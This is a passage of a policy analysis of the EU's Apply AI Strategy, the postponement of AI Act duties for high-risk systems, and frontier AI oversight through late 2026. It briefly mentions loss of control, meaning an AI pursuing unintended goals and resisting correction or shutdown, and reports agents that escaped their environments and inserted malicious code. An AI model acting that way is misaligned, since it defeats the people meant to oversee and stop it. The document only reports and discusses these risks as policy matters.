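When the missing duties start on 2 December 2027, high-risk systems already in use, including this city's, will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act had the same 2030 deadline but exempted only systems in use before August 2026. The omnibus moved that cut-off by 16 months, so the city can run its system for three years and seven months without duties that would have applied from the start under the old dates.

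The impact assessment is meant to come before a system's first use, but this city could do its first one after several years of using the system to make decisions.

The exemption also lets a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off keep selling exempt copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A private bank with a loan-scoring system has no 2030 deadline, so it might never have to comply. EDRi and its partners pointed out that this rewards companies for getting systems onto the market early. AI suppliers update their products often, and a big enough update would end the exemption, but that gives them a reason to call updates minor or put off improvements.

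The omnibus does give the city one new way to check whether the system discriminates. The city may now process sensitive data, such as claimants' ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary and it meets conditions on security and deletion. EDRi and its partners fear that this will make the use of sensitive data in AI routine. It could also help the city find a bias it would otherwise miss, though the law does not require the city to look for one.

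The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that the missing duties matter a good deal, even where the GDPR already applies. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory processing of applicants' data, but only in December 2021, almost a year after the government had resigned over the affair and too late for the parents. The case also shows the risk of judging AI after the event, as Draghi prefers, at least where a wrong decision can ruin a family before anyone reviews the system.

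The wider digital package would amend the GDPR, and the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating those amendments in July 2026, according to White & Case.

### Did the strategy cause the delay?

The dates rule out a simple version of this charge. Poland, the Czech Republic and the chief executives had all asked for a delay by early July 2025, and officials were discussing one before the Commission published the strategy. The standards would have been late even without the strategy. The EU was also under pressure from the Trump administration, which had been attacking its rules since February.

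The Apply AI Strategy and the delay to the AI Act have a common origin, since Draghi's report and the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* had both paired faster adoption with simpler rules. CCIA Europe also linked the two aims in its response to the consultation. The delay is therefore good evidence for the critics' view of the Commission's priorities in 2025, but weak evidence about the strategy itself, which offered companies help in meeting the Act's duties.

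The critics have a better argument about how the two policies work together. In the strategy, the European Commission cited a survey in which 52% of public managers already had at least one AI system in their administration and 63% were planning new projects. It promised to speed up the use of generative AI in public administrations, and six weeks later it proposed to postpone the duties that would have covered the riskiest of those projects. It could have made an early fundamental rights assessment a condition of EU support for public bodies, which would have required no new standard and no change to the AI Act. As things stand, a city that follows the Commission's advice promptly will have fewer duties until 2030 than one that waits until 2028.

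## Does the strategy neglect the dangers of the most capable AI?

A city that uses AI to score benefit claims can treat its residents unfairly. AI safety advocates worry more about frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and about harm that could reach people anywhere. They fear that someone with little training might misuse a model to make a biological weapon or break into the computers of a hundred hospitals. They also fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and the developers can no longer correct it or shut it down.

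Dignum's Question Zero and the AI Act's high-risk duties do little about either danger. A town hall that decides against a chatbot is just as exposed to a criminal who uses the same model to attack its network. A model could also cause harm before any European organisation adopted it, for instance while its developer was testing it. But adoption does affect how much damage a failure would do. If a city lets AI agents, which act on their own, handle its payments, it has more to lose when one goes wrong.

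### What the Commission promised on frontier AI

The Apply AI Strategy is mostly about adoption, but it also says that models are getting better at remembering, reasoning and acting on their own, and that this progress is "paving the way towards" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any mental task a person can. The Commission then calls frontier AI a "strategic asset" and makes it a priority for European models to strengthen sovereignty and competitiveness in a "trustworthy and human centric manner". It does not explain there how people could stay in charge of such systems, as a safety advocate would expect. The main text mentions losing control only once, in the chapter on farming, as one reason farmers hesitate to use AI.

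The practical result is the Frontier AI Initiative, through which the Commission wants to bring together leading companies and research groups and hold EU-wide competitions to develop open frontier models. Winners get free use of the EU's public supercomputers, and public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe get access to the finished models. The Commission also counts on AI gigafactories, which are planned, very large data centres. Stanciuc reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) that the gigafactory plan had "yet to fully take off" by November 2026 because member states were arguing over the EU's next long-term budget.

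The Commission uses the word "frontier" broadly, including for a planned model of the Earth's weather and climate. There is no serious concern that a weather model will resist being switched off. The dangers come mainly from general-purpose models and agents, which the Commission also wants Europe to build.

The strategy's safety promises for the most capable AI are mostly aims. It says that support for European frontier AI "with safety and security as integral features, is needed", but sets no test, budget or deadline. For the space sector, it promises to support frontier models with safety "embedded by design", without explaining what the design has to achieve. RAISE, a new EU scheme for AI in science, is a little more definite because the Commission promised a pilot phase. RAISE will support basic research on "safe and secure frontier AI", but the Commission lists this under advancing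 AI's capabilities, so the money could go to making models stronger as well as safer.

The Commission's firmest promise in this area is to fund AI tools that detect cyber threats and software vulnerabilities, which would help against cyberattacks, one kind of misuse. It also lists the international network of AI safety and security institutes among the bodies it will work with. It leaves the supervision of frontier models to the AI Office, under the AI Act.

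The lack of a safety test matters more because the models are to be open. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies. The Commission could have required competition winners to show that their models were safe to publish, but the strategy does not. But other developers already publish capable open models, so a European one would add much to this risk only if it were more capable than those.

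There is also a safety argument for the initiative. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface says in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. If she is right, engineers who had trained a frontier model in Europe would make better inspectors for the AI Office.

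### Should the Commission have mentioned AGI at all?

Open Future objected to the same passage for the opposite reason. Tarkowski found it "worrying" that the Commission even mentioned AGI. He wants European work on frontier models to follow a "normal AI policy framework", which assumes that AI will develop slowly and change the economy gradually. He also wants Europe to build small and specialised models, and fears that it will otherwise join a race on terms set by the dominant companies. He still wants policy to take systemic risks into account.

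The first half of that forecast has held up badly. Less than a year later, the head of one leading AI developer was urging his competitors to slow down. The second half has held up better, at least in Europe, where four in five enterprises were still not using AI in 2025. It is quite possible that models will improve very quickly while most firms take years to find a use for them, in which case Tarkowski would be right about adoption but wrong about AI development.

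The Commission's passage is hard to defend whether or not AGI is coming. If it is, a plan to put AI agents into factories, public offices and defence needs some account of how people will keep control of them. If it is not, the Commission should not have used the prospect of AGI to introduce the Frontier AI Initiative.

### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The Commission's best reply is again that the AI Act supplies the safeguards, and it is stronger here than for high-risk systems. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, two months before the strategy came out, and the AI omnibus did not postpone them. All developers of such models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document the model and explain it to companies that build on it, though many open models are exempt from this.

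Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The developer has to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave,
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU,
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, and
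- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. It lists four risks that developers must always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The code therefore names the dangers that are hard to find in the strategy. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it when it came out, but companies that do not sign must still meet the duties in some other way.

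Open models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties. A competition winner in the Frontier AI Initiative that trained and released a model above the threshold would have to test it as thoroughly as an American company would. This answers much of the worry about the missing safety condition, although a smaller model could fall outside the duties and still be useful to a criminal.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After four months, it is too early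 to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

The AI Act has gaps that matter for the strategy. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for defence, yet in the strategy's defence chapter the Commission notes an expectation that frontier models could bring "strategic and military superiority", and promises secure computing power to train defence models. The Commission cannot cite the Act to answer critics about those systems. It is also less clear how far the Act's duties apply to models that a company keeps for its own use, which a developer would first use to build better AI.

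Geography also limits the Act. It covers any model offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. But if the Commission took an American model off the European market, the developer could still run it in the United States, and a system that escaped its developer's control there could do damage in Europe. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that sceptics in the European Parliament raised a similar doubt, pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

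### Did policy change in autumn 2026?

Ursula von der Leyen was much more direct about these dangers in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026 than the Commission was in the strategy. She warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing danger from models that improve themselves, as Soares and Jahangir reported. She mentioned recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She said chief executives had told her it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

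Von der Leyen promised to bring the main AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier". The phrase came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. Four days earlier, Amodei had urged competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly and let outside evaluators work inside them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gave laboratories a reason to build safely.

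The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three initiatives on AI. Two are the meeting with the laboratories and continued work with partner countries on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers. Only the third is about using AI, in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, and defence and space. This is a clear change of emphasis from the strategy.

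The commitment is still thin, since von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale", and it is odd for an authority that can fine these companies to ask how it can support them. But there is a practical reason to ask. The AI Act does not let the Commission set a common pace for the whole industry, and competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. Amodei had asked for an exemption from American antitrust law, and European companies could need something similar from the Commission.

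Risto Uuk works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for a system that nobody can show to be under meaningful human control. He was talking about the speech and EU policy in general, but the strategy also lacks all three.

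The AI Act partly provides the last two, since the AI Office can have independent experts evaluate a model and the Commission can take it off the market. The Act draws red lines by banning certain uses, but it does not specify how dangerous a model must be before the Commission has to stop it. Under the code of practice, developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused von der Leyen of praising guardrails after the Commission had worked with the tech industry to weaken digital rules. His criticism is fairer when applied to the delayed duties for high-risk AI than to the rules on frontier models, which legislators left in place.

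The speech was also a call for more adoption. Rudl (2026), in *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* ("We want artificial intelligence"), took its message to be that AI should spread everywhere in society. Von der Leyen argued that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. In the strategy, by contrast, the Commission had wanted Europe to "achieve excellence in frontier AI". If Europe now concentrates on using foreign models, it will add less to the race between developers but depend more on how carefully American and Chinese companies test what they sell.

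EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had chosen to focus it on competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" and international cooperation on governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). He invited Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which had signed the 2025 letter asking for a pause in the AI Act, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to today's AI and now warns of its dangers. Mensch was due to discuss Europe's place in the AI industry, and Hinton was to join the talks on safety, cybersecurity and jobs, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) confirms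 that both took part.

Leaders do not normally adopt formal conclusions at informal meetings like this one. Afterwards Costa called for faster adoption, less dependence on others and more investment, and stressed supervision and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Von der Leyen expected seven gigafactories to mobilise around €30 billion, and promised a financing proposal for Europe's wider technological ambitions at the leaders' next meeting, two weeks later. Costa promised that the EU would return to supervision and governance in February 2027. Hinton's presence brought the dangers to the attention of all 27 governments, but the leaders left with more definite plans for data centres than for safety.

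In his blueprint of 30 November, Snabe, the industrial AI envoy, said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China. He called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, as Euronews reported in *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Faster certification would make little difference to frontier models, because developers do not need a certificate to release them in the EU. Simpler rules could affect these models considerably if the Commission's promised review reopens the duties on general-purpose models.
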